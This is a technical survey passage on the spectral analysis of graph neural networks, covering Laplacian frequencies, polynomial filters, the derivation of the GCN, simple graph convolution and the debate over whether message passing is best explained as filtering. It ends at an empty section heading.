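# Spectral analysis of graph neural networks: Laplacian filters and the behaviour of message passing

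## Graphs, the Laplacian and message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes outputs for a graph or its nodes from the nodes' data and the edges that join them. The graph may be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, or a citation network in which the task is to predict each paper's field. Most GNNs work by message passing, in which each layer computes a node's new features from its old ones and a summary of its neighbours' features. In signal processing terms, each layer is a filter that amplifies some patterns on the graph and damps others according to the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Spectral analysis is the study of GNNs as filters of this kind.

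### The Laplacian and its frequencies

Take an undirected graph with $n$ nodes. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, and in a classification task also a label that names its class. The features of all nodes form the rows of a matrix $X$. A column $x$ of $X$ holds one number per node and is called a graph signal in signal processing. Cora, one of the test graphs in Kipf and Welling's *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), is a citation network with 2,708 documents as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each document has 1,433 features that record its words and belongs to one of seven classes.

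Two matrices describe the edges. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The degree matrix $D$ has each node's number of neighbours, its degree $d_i$, on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is their difference, $L = D - A$. Multiplying a signal by $L$ compares every node with its neighbours:

$$(Lx)_i = \sum_{j \sim i} (x_i - x_j),$$

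where the sum runs over the neighbours $j$ of node $i$.

Much of the theory rests on the number $x^\top L x$. The $D$ part of it is $\sum_i d_i x_i^2$. Since node $i$ sits on $d_i$ edges, this is the same as adding up $x_i^2 + x_j^2$ over all edges. The $A$ part is $2x_i x_j$ for every edge. Subtracting one from the other leaves a sum of squares over the edge set $E$:

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{(i,j) \in E} (x_i - x_j)^2.$$

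This sum is the Dirichlet energy of the signal. It is zero when connected nodes have equal values, and every difference across an edge adds to it. (Kipf and Welling sum over all ordered pairs of nodes, which counts each edge twice and gives $2x^\top L x$; stray factors of two are common in this literature.) The energy depends on the graph as well as the signal. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the same signal on the same nodes has energy 0.14, 1.31 or 1.81, depending on which of three sets of edges joins the nodes.

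Because $L$ is symmetric, it has $n$ orthonormal eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. Each eigenvector $u$ satisfies $u^\top L u = \lambda\, u^\top u = \lambda$, so its eigenvalue is its Dirichlet energy. Eigenvalues are called graph frequencies because eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues change more across edges. The lowest frequency is 0, and on a connected graph its eigenvector is constant. In order of increasing eigenvalue, each later eigenvector has the least energy of all unit signals orthogonal to the earlier ones. On a random sensor network, Shuman and colleagues counted the edges whose two ends have opposite signs and found more of them for eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues.

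In the plain Laplacian a node with a thousand neighbours enters a thousand terms of the energy, and no fixed ceiling on the frequencies holds for all graphs. Work on GNNs mostly uses the normalised Laplacian instead,

$$L_{\mathrm{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

whose energy compares the values after dividing each by the square root of its node's degree:

$$x^\top L_{\mathrm{sym}}\, x = \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \left( \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right)^2.$$

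The eigenvalues of $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$ lie between 0 and 2. *Eigenvalues and the Laplacian of a graph*, the opening chapter of Fan Chung's textbook on spectral graph theory, derives the upper limit by applying the inequality $(a-b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$ to each edge. Equality requires $a = -b$ on every edge, so 2 is an eigenvalue only if some connected component of the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes fall into two groups and every edge runs from one group to the other.

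Normalising also changes the pattern at frequency 0 from a constant to one proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$, so a "smooth" signal now has values that agree after dividing by $\sqrt{d_i}$. *A Survey on Spectral Graph Neural Networks* (Bo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the constant vector for this pattern, which is right only if all nodes have the same degree.

### The graph Fourier transform and filters

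What follows holds for either Laplacian. Put the eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, so that $L = U \Lambda U^\top$. The graph Fourier transform of a signal is

$$\hat{x} = U^\top x.$$

The $k$-th entry of $\hat{x}$ is the amount of the $k$-th pattern in the signal, and $x = U\hat{x}$ reconstructs the signal. In these coordinates the Dirichlet energy is $\sum_k \lambda_k \hat{x}_k^2$.

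A graph filter is an operation of the form

$$g(L) = U g(\Lambda) U^\top.$$

First, $U^\top$ splits the signal into patterns. Then $g(\Lambda)$ multiplies the component at each frequency $\lambda$ by the number $g(\lambda)$, and $U$ adds the results back together. The function $g$ is the frequency response. Eigenvectors are not unique (if $u$ is one, so is $-u$), but the filter is the same whichever ones are used in $U$.

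Denoising is a simple example. Suppose $y$ is a noisy copy of a signal that should be smooth. Shuman and colleagues look for the signal $z$ that minimises $\|z-y\|^2 + \gamma\, z^\top L z$, where the first term keeps $z$ close to the data and the second penalises differences across edges. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(I + \gamma L)z = y$, so $z$ is a filtered version of $y$ with response $g(\lambda) = 1/(1+\gamma\lambda)$. This is a low-pass filter, which leaves the component at frequency 0 unchanged and shrinks all the others, by more at higher frequencies.

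Finding all the eigenvectors takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes, which is impractical for large graphs. Polynomial filters avoid this step. If $g(\lambda) = a_0 + a_1\lambda + \dots + a_K\lambda^K$, then $g(L) = a_0 I + a_1 L + \dots + a_K L^K$, which can be computed without eigenvectors. The entry of $L^k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is zero whenever nodes $i$ and $j$ are more than $k$ steps apart. A filter of degree $K$ therefore mixes values only between nodes within $K$ steps of each other, and a computer can apply it in $K$ rounds, each of which combines every node's value with those of its direct neighbours.

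### A worked example: the path of three nodes

Let three nodes stand in a row, with one edge between nodes 1 and 2 and another between nodes 2 and 3. The degrees are 1, 2 and 1, and the normalised Laplacian is

$$L_{\mathrm{sym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 0 \\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 1 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \\ 0 & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Chung's chapter has a formula for the eigenvalues of a path of $n$ nodes, $1 - \cos\frac{\pi k}{n-1}$ for $k = 0, \dots, n-1$. With three nodes it gives 0, 1 and 2. The eigenvectors, before scaling to unit length, are

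- $(1, \sqrt2, 1)$ at $\lambda = 0$, the square roots of the degrees;
- $(1, 0, -1)$ at $\lambda = 1$, which sets the two ends against each other;
- $(1, -\sqrt2, 1)$ at $\lambda = 2$, which changes sign across both edges.

The last eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2, exists because the path is bipartite, with the two ends in one group and the middle in the other. As a check, multiplying this eigenvector by the matrix changes its first entry from 1 to $1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\sqrt2 = 2$.

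Now let node 1 have the feature 4 and the others 0, so $x = (4, 0, 0)$. The amount of each pattern in $x$ is its dot product with $x$ divided by its own squared length. The dot product is 4 each time and the squared lengths are 4, 2 and 4, so the amounts are 1, 2 and 1:

$$(4,0,0) = 1\cdot(1,\sqrt2,1) + 2\cdot(1,0,-1) + 1\cdot(1,-\sqrt2,1).$$

With unit-length eigenvectors, the coefficients become $\hat{x} = (2, 2\sqrt2, 2)$. The energy is then $0\cdot4 + 1\cdot8 + 2\cdot4 = 16$. Summing over the edges gives the same total, since the first edge contributes $(4-0)^2 = 16$ and the second contributes 0.

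To see a filter at work, take the matrix $S = I - L_{\mathrm{sym}} = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, which replaces each node's value by a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. A matrix that mixes neighbours' features in this way is a propagation matrix, and its eigenvalues are $\mu = 1 - \lambda$, here 1, 0 and −1. It keeps the first pattern, deletes the second and flips the sign of the third:

$$Sx = (1,\sqrt2,1) - (1,-\sqrt2,1) = (0, 2\sqrt2, 0).$$

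Direct multiplication gives the same answer. The feature of node 1 moves to its only neighbour, with weight $1/\sqrt2$. A second application produces $(2, 0, 2)$ and a third returns to $(0, 2\sqrt2, 0)$. The values keep alternating because the pattern at $\lambda = 2$ changes sign at each step without shrinking. Averaging $S$ with the identity matrix stops the oscillation. The response becomes $1 - \lambda/2$, which is 1, ½ and 0 on the three patterns, and the signal goes from $(4,0,0)$ to $(2, \sqrt2, 0)$, then to $(1.5, \sqrt2, 0.5)$, and converges to $(1, \sqrt2, 1)$, where the two end nodes have the same value. This is a small example of oversmoothing, the loss of differences between node features as layers are added.

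### Message passing and the GCN

The general form of message passing comes from chemistry. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models fit one scheme, and they used variants of it to predict 13 properties of small organic molecules from a collection of about 134,000. If $h_i^{(t)}$ stands for the features of node $i$ after $t$ layers, one layer consists of

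$$m_i = \sum_{j \sim i} M_t\big(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}\big), \qquad h_i^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{UPD}_t\big(h_i^{(t)}, m_i\big).$$

The message function $M_t$ computes a message from a node, a neighbour and any features $e_{ij}$ of the edge between them, such as the type of a chemical bond. The update function $\mathrm{UPD}_t$ combines the summed messages with the node's old features. Training adjusts both functions. If the task asks for one output per graph, a readout function combines the final features of all nodes. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues, 2026) allows any summary of the neighbours that does not depend on their order, so a mean or a maximum can replace the sum. The definition does not use eigenvalues, and neither $M_t$ nor $\mathrm{UPD}_t$ has to be linear.

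The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a much simpler special case. It first joins every node to itself, so that the adjacency matrix becomes $\tilde{A} = A + I$ and the degrees become $\tilde{d}_i = d_i + 1$, the diagonal of $\tilde{D}$. With $S = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ and the features of all nodes in the rows of $H^{(t)}$, one layer is

$$H^{(t+1)} = \sigma\big(S H^{(t)} W^{(t)}\big).$$

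Three things happen in it.

1. *Aggregation.* Multiplying by $S$ replaces each node's features by a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours', with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$ for node $j$. People call this averaging, loosely: the weights add up to exactly one if the node and its neighbours all have the same degree, and otherwise in general they do not.
2. *Weights.* Multiplying by the trained matrix $W^{(t)}$ mixes the different features within each node, in the same way at every node. Nothing moves along edges.
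3. *Nonlinearity.* The function $\sigma$ acts on every number separately. The usual choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.

Kipf and Welling derived this layer by simplifying a polynomial filter. Gilmer and colleagues wrote the same model as message passing. Each message is a neighbour's features times a degree factor, and the update multiplies the summed messages by $W$ and applies ReLU.

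Self-loops change the frequencies. On the three-node path, the degrees become 2, 3 and 2, and the eigenvalues of $S$ become 1, ½ and −⅙. These correspond to frequencies 0, ½ and 7/6 of the new graph's normalised Laplacian. The pattern that oscillated indefinitely without self-loops now loses five-sixths of its magnitude at every step.

Aggregation is a filter in the full sense, and the weights are consistent with this description because they recombine features without moving any component to a different frequency $\lambda$. The nonlinearity, however, can create components at new frequencies. On the three-node path without self-loops, the signal $(1, 0, -1)$ consists only of frequency 1. ReLU turns it into $(1, 0, 0)$, which is a quarter of the signal decomposed above, so it contains a quarter of the pattern at frequency 0, half of the pattern at frequency 1 and a quarter of the pattern at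 frequency 2. No response $g(\lambda)$ can produce the new components at frequencies 0 and 2, because a filter only multiplies components that are already there.

### Labels, homophily and a model graph

Much of the evidence about GNNs concerns transductive node classification, where the network trains on the features and edges of all the nodes in one graph but the labels of only a few, and then predicts the remaining labels. On Cora, Kipf and Welling trained a two-layer GCN with 20 labels per class, or 140 of the 2,708 nodes, and computed the training loss only on those nodes.

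A graph is homophilic if its edges tend to join nodes with the same label, and heterophilic if they tend to join nodes with different labels. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the examples of a citation network, where papers cite others in their own field, and a supply chain, where suppliers deal with manufacturers and not with each other. The simplest measure is edge homophily $h$, the fraction of edges whose ends share a label. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a small number of labels is more useful when $h$ is high, because a node's neighbours are good evidence about its class.

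Edge homophily $h$ should be interpreted with some care when classes differ in size, because it can be high even if nodes have no tendency to connect to their own class. Mironov and Prokhorenkova consider random graphs of 100 nodes whose edges are independent of the labels. The expected value of $h$ is 0.5 if the two classes are equal in size and 0.96 if they split 98 to 2.

With two classes, $h$ is also a statement about frequency. Let the signal be $+\sqrt{d_i}$ on one class and $-\sqrt{d_i}$ on the other. In the normalised energy every edge between the classes contributes $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$ and every edge within a class contributes 0, while the squared length of the signal is the sum of the degrees, $2|E|$. The average frequency of the labels, weighted by how much of each pattern they contain, is therefore

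$$\frac{4(1-h)|E|}{2|E|} = 2(1-h).$$

Homophilic labels are a low-frequency signal, and fully heterophilic labels are at the top of the frequency range. On the three-node path, the labels $(+,-,+)$ have homophily $h = 0$ and match the signs of the eigenvector $(1, -\sqrt2, 1)$, which has frequency 2.

To prove theorems, researchers need graphs whose properties they can set. They usually use the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), a random graph in which hidden classes influence both the edges and the noisy node features, from *Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues, 2018). *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2021) uses a two-class version, which assigns each node to a class by coin toss and connects two nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. Each node's features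 are its class's mean plus Gaussian noise.

### What the filter description has to explain

Researchers disagree widely about how much the filter description explains about message-passing networks. Bo and colleagues regard learned filters as directly interpretable, since the response shows which frequencies matter for the labels. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that in node classification spectral GNNs "neither meaningfully capture the graph spectrum nor reliably improve performance", and they attribute the good results to plain message passing. Vasileiou and colleagues hold that the filter and message-passing descriptions suit different theoretical questions. The dispute matters in practice because researchers use frequencies to explain why node features grow alike with depth, when smoothing helps a classifier, what makes deep networks fail, whether richer filters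 classify better, and why some networks are robust or generalise well. In each case, the filter description is useful only if the frequencies and the response predict what a trained network does, with its weights and nonlinearities in place.

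## The view that graph convolutions are frequency filters

On the spectral view, a graph layer's frequency response describes most of what matters about the layer. Henaff, Bruna and LeCun (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Networks on Graph-Structured Data*, wrote that learning a filter on a graph "amounts to learning spectral multipliers", one number for each frequency. This was close to a definition for them because they designed their layers in the frequency domain. The view became an empirical claim when researchers applied it to the GCN, whose formula contains no frequencies. These researchers argued that the GCN is a low-pass filter and that this accounts for most of its accuracy.

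### From wavelets to trained filters

The mathematics came from signal processing and at first involved no learning. A wavelet is a short pattern that analysts shift and stretch to pick out features of different sizes in a signal. Neither operation has an obvious meaning on a graph, because arithmetic on node numbers is meaningless. In *Wavelets on Graphs via Spectral Graph Theory*, Hammond, Vandergheynst and Gribonval (2009) stretched the frequency response instead of the signal. They chose a function $g$ and applied the filter $g(tL)$, at each scale $t$, to a signal that is 1 at one node and 0 elsewhere, which gives a wavelet centred on that node. Computing all the eigenvectors is infeasible beyond a few thousand nodes, so they approximated $g$ by a polynomial, which they could apply by repeatedly multiplying by $L$.

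Bruna, Szlam and colleagues (2013), in *Spectral Networks and Deep Locally Connected Networks on Graphs*, made the response trainable. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th input feature, written as a signal over all nodes, their layer computes the $j$-th output feature as

$$x'_j = \sigma\Big(U \sum_i F_{ij}\, U^\top x_i\Big),$$

where each $F_{ij}$ is a diagonal matrix with a free number for every frequency. This is the spectral view in its purest form, and it has practical defects. The number of parameters grows with the graph, every pass needs expensive multiplications by $U$ and $U^\top$, and nothing makes the filter local. Bruna and colleagues reasoned that on a regular grid a local filter has a smooth response. They therefore trained only a few values of the response and interpolated the rest with cubic splines.

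Bruna and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with each image reduced to 400 randomly placed pixels. A layer with free multipliers misclassified 2.6% of the digits. Using 32 trained values per filter lowered the error to 2.3% with half as many parameters. A wider network with smooth filters reached 1.8%, the same as a fully connected network with about 70 times as many parameters. The lowest error, 1.3%, came from a network that clustered nearby pixels and didn't use frequencies.

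The next step removed the eigenvectors altogether. In ChebNet, the model of Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, the response is a polynomial with trained coefficients $\theta_k$:

$$g(\lambda) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \theta_k\, T_k\!\left(\frac{2\lambda}{\lambda_{\max}} - 1\right).$$

The $T_k$ are the Chebyshev polynomials, defined by $T_0(z) = 1$, $T_1(z) = z$ and $T_k(z) = 2z\,T_{k-1}(z) - T_{k-2}(z)$. They suit inputs between −1 and 1, which is the reason for rescaling by the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$. The number of coefficients no longer depends on the size of the graph, and the number of operations grows with $K$ times the number of edges.

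On the full MNIST images, with each pixel joined to its eight nearest neighbours, ChebNet classified 99.14% of the digits correctly. The same architecture reached 97.15% with spline filters and 96.28% with free multipliers. Free multipliers can produce every response that the polynomial can, so the polynomial did better because it excludes most of the responses they allow. An ordinary image network scored 99.33%. Defferrard and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap may arise because the edges of a general graph have no up, down, left or right, so no filter $g(L)$ can treat the pixel above differently from the pixel to the left.

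### Deriving the GCN

Kipf and Welling began with ChebNet's filter on the normalised Laplacian and simplified it in four steps. They first set $K = 1$, which leaves

$$g(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \theta_1\left(\frac{2\lambda}{\lambda_{\max}} - 1\right).$$

They chose this because they expected a stack of such layers to recover a rich class of filters and to overfit less to local neighbourhoods on graphs where some nodes have very many neighbours.

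They then set $\lambda_{\max} = 2$, so the response becomes $\theta_0 + \theta_1(\lambda - 1)$. They called this an approximation and expected training to adjust for it, but it doesn't restrict the filter as long as both coefficients are free, because the formula can produce every straight line in $\lambda$ with either the true $\lambda_{\max}$ or 2.

The third step ties the coefficients together, with $\theta = \theta_0 = -\theta_1$:

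$$g(\lambda) = \theta(2 - \lambda), \qquad g(L_{\mathrm{sym}}) = \theta\big(I + D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}\big).$$

Kipf and Welling tied the coefficients to save parameters and operations, but this also makes the filter low-pass. With free coefficients, a layer could learn $\theta_0 = \theta_1 = 1$, which gives the response $\lambda$ and removes the lowest frequency. After the tie, every possible response is largest at frequency 0 and vanishes at frequency 2.

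The matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so ten layers would multiply the lowest pattern by 1,024. To prevent this, Kipf and Welling replaced it with $S = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, the propagation matrix with self-loops. They called this substitution the renormalisation trick. The new matrix is not derived from the old one, and on a connected graph of more than two nodes, no value of $\theta$ makes the two equal. Halving the old matrix would have stopped the growth just as well, with response $1 - \lambda/2$.

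The algebra therefore leads from ChebNet to a straight-line response, and the later steps are design choices. It is disputed whether a layer reached in this way should be called "spectral". The distinction between algebra and design is easy to lose. *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)* (2025) includes a table of architectures and their frequency responses, which lists the GCN's as $2(1 - \lambda/2)$, the response of the tied filter before the renormalisation.

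Kipf and Welling compared the candidates in a two-layer network on three citation graphs. The figures are mean accuracies in percent over 100 runs, and $\tilde\lambda$ is a frequency of the graph with self-loops.

| Rule in each layer | Response | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, degree 2 | any quadratic | 81.2 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| Free coefficients, degree 1 | any straight line | 80.0 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
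| Tied coefficients | $2 - \lambda$ | 79.2 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
| Neighbours only | $1 - \lambda$ | 80.5 | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| Renormalised (the GCN) | $1 - \tilde\lambda$ | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| No graph | $1$ | 55.1 | 46.5 | 71.4 |

The GCN did best on all three graphs, but on Cora every rule that used the graph came within 2.3 points of it, while the network without the graph scored 26 points lower. Accuracy also does not follow how thoroughly a rule removes high frequencies. The rule $1 - \lambda$ passes frequency 2 at full strength, yet on two of the three graphs it beat the tied filter, which removes that frequency.

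### What self-loops change

On the three-node path, self-loops change the multipliers of the three patterns from 1, 0 and −1 to 1, ½ and −⅙. After ten steps with self-loops, the multipliers are 1, about 0.001 and about 0.00000002, so only the lowest-frequency pattern is left. Without self-loops, the highest-frequency pattern would keep its full strength.

Self-loops also change two of the patterns. The lowest changes from $(1, \sqrt2, 1)$ to $(\sqrt2, \sqrt3, \sqrt2)$. The highest changes from $(1, -\sqrt2, 1)$ to $(\sqrt3, -2\sqrt2, \sqrt3)$, which has more of its weight on the middle node. The remaining pattern, $(1, 0, -1)$, stays the same. The GCN's propagation matrix is therefore an exact filter for the graph with self-loops, but in general not for the original graph.

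Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* that adding self-loops of any positive weight to any undirected graph without isolated nodes reduces the largest eigenvalue of its normalised Laplacian. On Cora, it falls from 2 to about 1.5. NT and Maehara (2019) proved in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* that every non-zero eigenvalue shrinks, and shrinks further as the self-loops get heavier. They warned against very heavy self-loops, which push all frequencies towards zero, so that everything in the data counts as smooth.

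Neither theorem guarantees that the highest frequencies fall far enough for the filter to be low-pass. Suppose every node has $p$ neighbours. Adding self-loops then leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and turns each frequency $\lambda$ into $\lambda p/(p+1)$. If the graph is also bipartite, the multiplier of its highest-frequency pattern changes from −1 to $-(p-1)/(p+1)$. With two neighbours per node, the multiplier is −⅓ and the pattern soon disappears. With 99 neighbours, it is −0.98, and after ten steps the pattern keeps 82% of its magnitude, while patterns near $\lambda = 1$ have almost vanished. Such a filter removes the middle of the frequency range and keeps both ends. Whether a propagation matrix is low-pass therefore depends on the graph. The term fits Cora well, where the multiplier at the top of the range is about −0.5 and ten steps reduce a pattern there to about 0.001 of its original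 magnitude.

### Removing the nonlinearities

If filtering does most of the work in a GCN, then a network that only filters should be nearly as accurate. Wu and colleagues built one by deleting the nonlinearities between layers. The weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $\Theta$, and the prediction is

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(S^K X\, \Theta\big),$$

where softmax turns scores into class probabilities. They called this simple graph convolution (SGC). It filters the features once, with the fixed response $(1 - \tilde\lambda)^K$, and then fits an ordinary linear classifier. *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* gives conditions (2022) under which a GCN reduces to the same fixed filter: the nonlinearities must have no effect, for instance because all intermediate values are positive, and the weight matrices must be identities. The second condition is stricter than necessary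 if the aim is only to have a filter, since the weights leave the frequencies alone.

SGC was about as accurate as the GCN on the citation graphs, scoring 81.0% against 81.4% on Cora, 71.9% against 70.9% on Citeseer and 78.9% against 79.0% on Pubmed. The two also performed similarly on Cora when Wu and colleagues varied the number of labels per class from 1 to 80. On a graph of 233,000 Reddit posts, SGC trained in 2.7 seconds and scored 94.9, while FastGCN, a sampling version of the GCN, took 270 seconds and scored 93.7. The best nonlinear network in that comparison scored 96.4.

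One of their experiments tests the frequency account more directly. Without self-loops, an odd number of steps gives all frequencies above 1 negative multipliers, and an even number gives them positive ones. If those signs matter, accuracy should depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Wu and colleagues tried 2 to 10 steps and found that accuracy dropped markedly at odd numbers, but not once they added self-loops. This is good evidence that the frequency response predicts behaviour, at least for a linear model. However, the same effect can be described without frequencies, since on a graph with few odd cycles, a node's own features rarely return to it after an odd number of steps.

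SGC did much worse on tasks about whole graphs. On QM8, a dataset of small molecules with computed properties, its mean error was 0.03, three times that of the best spectral networks with nonlinearities. On two graph classification tasks it equalled a GCN-based model but fell far behind the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the neighbours' features without normalising by degree. Wu and colleagues concluded that the GCN's power probably comes from repeated propagation rather than nonlinear feature extraction. Their results support this for node classification on graphs like Cora.

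### The graph as a way to remove noise

NT and Maehara proposed an explanation for why such a simple model works. They assumed that the features consist of a low-frequency true signal plus noise, and that the true signal is enough to solve the task. Under these assumptions, the graph is useful only for removing the noise.

To test the assumption on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, NT and Maehara computed the eigenvectors, rebuilt the features from only the lowest frequencies, and trained a two-layer perceptron (a small ordinary neural network) on the result. Accuracy tended to peak within the lowest 20% of the spectrum. On Cora, adding higher frequencies only reduced accuracy. Cora was also where networks that use the edges most outperformed a perceptron trained on the raw features. Adding artificial noise changed accuracy at the low frequencies relatively little.

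They also worked out what filtering costs. Let the true signal $\bar X$ have no frequency above a small number $\epsilon$, let $Z$ be Gaussian noise, and filter $k$ times. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the distance between the filtered features and $\bar X$ is at most

$$\sqrt{k\epsilon}\;\|\bar X\| + O\!\left(\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)\, R(2k)}\right)\mathbb{E}\|Z\|,$$

where the norms weight each node by its degree and $R(2k)$ is the chance that a random walk is back at its starting node after $2k$ steps. The first term is the damage that filtering does to the signal, and it grows with $k$. The second is the noise that remains, and it shrinks as $k$ grows, because on typical graphs a long walk seldom ends where it began. A few steps therefore help if the signal is smooth enough. The theorem does not apply to labels that depend on high frequencies.

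A hard classification problem can still need a nonlinear classifier after filtering. NT and Maehara placed 4,000 points on two circles, one class on each, and joined every point to its five nearest neighbours. SGC scored 54.5%, little better than guessing. The GCN scored 83.9%, and a network that filters first and then applies a two-layer perceptron scored 84.6%. Nonlinearity is therefore necessary here, but not between the filtering steps. The filter-first network also performed about as well as the GCN on Cora (80.9% against 80.0%) and Citeseer (69.3% against 69.6%).

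In the same comparison, SGC reached 77.6% on Cora and 65.6% on Citeseer, while Wu and colleagues had measured 80.6% and 71.4%, also on random splits. Differences in training can evidently change these accuracies by more than most of the gaps between models. The title of NT and Maehara's paper ends with "All We Have is Low-Pass Filters", which is more than their evidence supports. Their main test of the low-frequency assumption used three citation graphs, where papers mostly cite their own field.

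### Measuring other architectures

Balcilar, Renton and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks in a Spectral Perspective*, extended the approach to layers not designed as filters. They wrote a layer as a sum of terms $CHW$, where $H$ holds the features, $W$ holds the weights and $C$ is any matrix that moves features between nodes. They computed $U^\top C\, U$, where $U$ contains the eigenvectors of the original graph. If $C$ is an exact filter, the result is diagonal and its diagonal is the frequency response. Otherwise, the diagonal gives an approximate response, and the off-diagonal entries show how much $C$ transfers from one frequency to another.

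On the three-node path, the GCN's matrix has the diagonal 0.99, 0.50 and −0.16. It also has an entry of 1/12 that links the lowest and highest patterns, because self-loops have altered both. For larger graphs Balcilar and colleagues derived the approximation

$$g(\lambda) \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda p}{p+1},$$

where $p$ is now the average degree. It is exact if all degrees are equal. On the path it predicts 1, 0.43 and −0.14, which is close to the measured values. The response crosses zero at $\lambda = 1 + 1/p$, so a denser graph has a lower cut-off.

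They also measured the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Its frequency response has no formula because the weights depend on the features. Over 240 random sets of attention weights on Cora, the average response had a shape similar to the GCN's, with more variation around it. ChebNet and the related CayleyNet, which uses ratios of polynomials, combine several responses that together cover most of the frequency range.

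To test whether coverage matters, Balcilar and colleagues turned each MNIST image into a graph of about 75 regions, with edges between adjacent regions and no position information. The accuracies are in percent.

| Model | Response | Brightness only | Brightness and degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | $1$ | 12.1 | 25.1 |
| GCN | $\approx 1 - \lambda p/(p+1)$ | 11.4 | 53.0 |
| GIN | $\approx 1 + \varepsilon + p(1 - \lambda)$, $\varepsilon$ trained | 65.0 | 75.2 |
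| GAT | no formula | 62.6 | 82.7 |
| CayleyNet | several | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| ChebNet | several | 91.1 | 92.1 |

The order is broadly what the spectral view predicts, with the widest coverage at the bottom of the table and the GCN near chance if it has only brightness to work with. But coverage cannot be the whole explanation. GAT's average response resembles the GCN's, and yet GAT was 51 points more accurate on brightness alone. ChebNet has other advantages too, since it uses a separate weight matrix for each of its responses and can reach beyond direct neighbours in one layer. (Whether richer filters also classify nodes better is a separate question.)

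### Frequencies that the input did not contain

All these measurements cover only the matrix that moves features between nodes, not the nonlinearity that follows it. Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Are More Than Filters*, tested how much that omission matters. They gave a GCN input signals from one part of the spectrum and trained it towards targets from another part, where the input had no energy. No filter can do this, but the GCN did on five real datasets. It produced high frequencies from low ones and low from high, even though its propagation matrix was the usual low-pass one.

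A two-layer GCN on the three-node path shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is $(2, 0, -2)$, which consists entirely of the middle pattern. Aggregation with self-loops halves it to $(1, 0, -1)$. The first layer has two hidden features, with weights $+1$ and $-1$, which become $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ after ReLU. The second layer adds them to get $(1, 0, 1)$, and a last aggregation gives about $(0.5, 0.82, 0.5)$. This output consists only of the lowest and highest patterns, neither of which was in the input. Any filter would have returned a multiple of $(1, 0, -1)$.

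Linear networks do not have this freedom. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks*, proved that spectral networks without nonlinearities can produce any signal if the Laplacian has no repeated eigenvalues and no frequency is missing from the node features. Dong and colleagues deliberately used node features with missing frequencies, and the GCN's nonlinearity compensated for them.

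Their experiment shows what a GCN can learn when new frequencies help fit the targets, but not that GCNs create many of them on ordinary labels. ReLU never increases the difference between two values, and NT and Maehara used this to bound the high frequencies it can create. If a signal has no frequency above $\epsilon$, the part of ReLU's output above $\sqrt\epsilon$ has at most a fraction $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the signal's squared size. This is small for smooth features, but large trained weights can amplify it. On Cora, linked papers tend to share a label, so training presumably does little to amplify it, which would explain why SGC performs almost as well there without the nonlinearities.

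## The view that message passing does the work and spectral language adds little

Sceptics of the spectral view accept that GCNs smooth features and that polynomial filters often classify well, but they deny that graph frequencies explain either fact. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral GNNs Rely Less on Graph Fourier Basis than Conceived*, argue that the Laplacian's eigenvectors contribute less than the theory implies. Jiang and colleagues go further and call on researchers to stop developing spectral GNNs for node classification. Most of their arguments are mathematical and short enough to check by hand, and some are much stronger than others.

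### Frequency without translation

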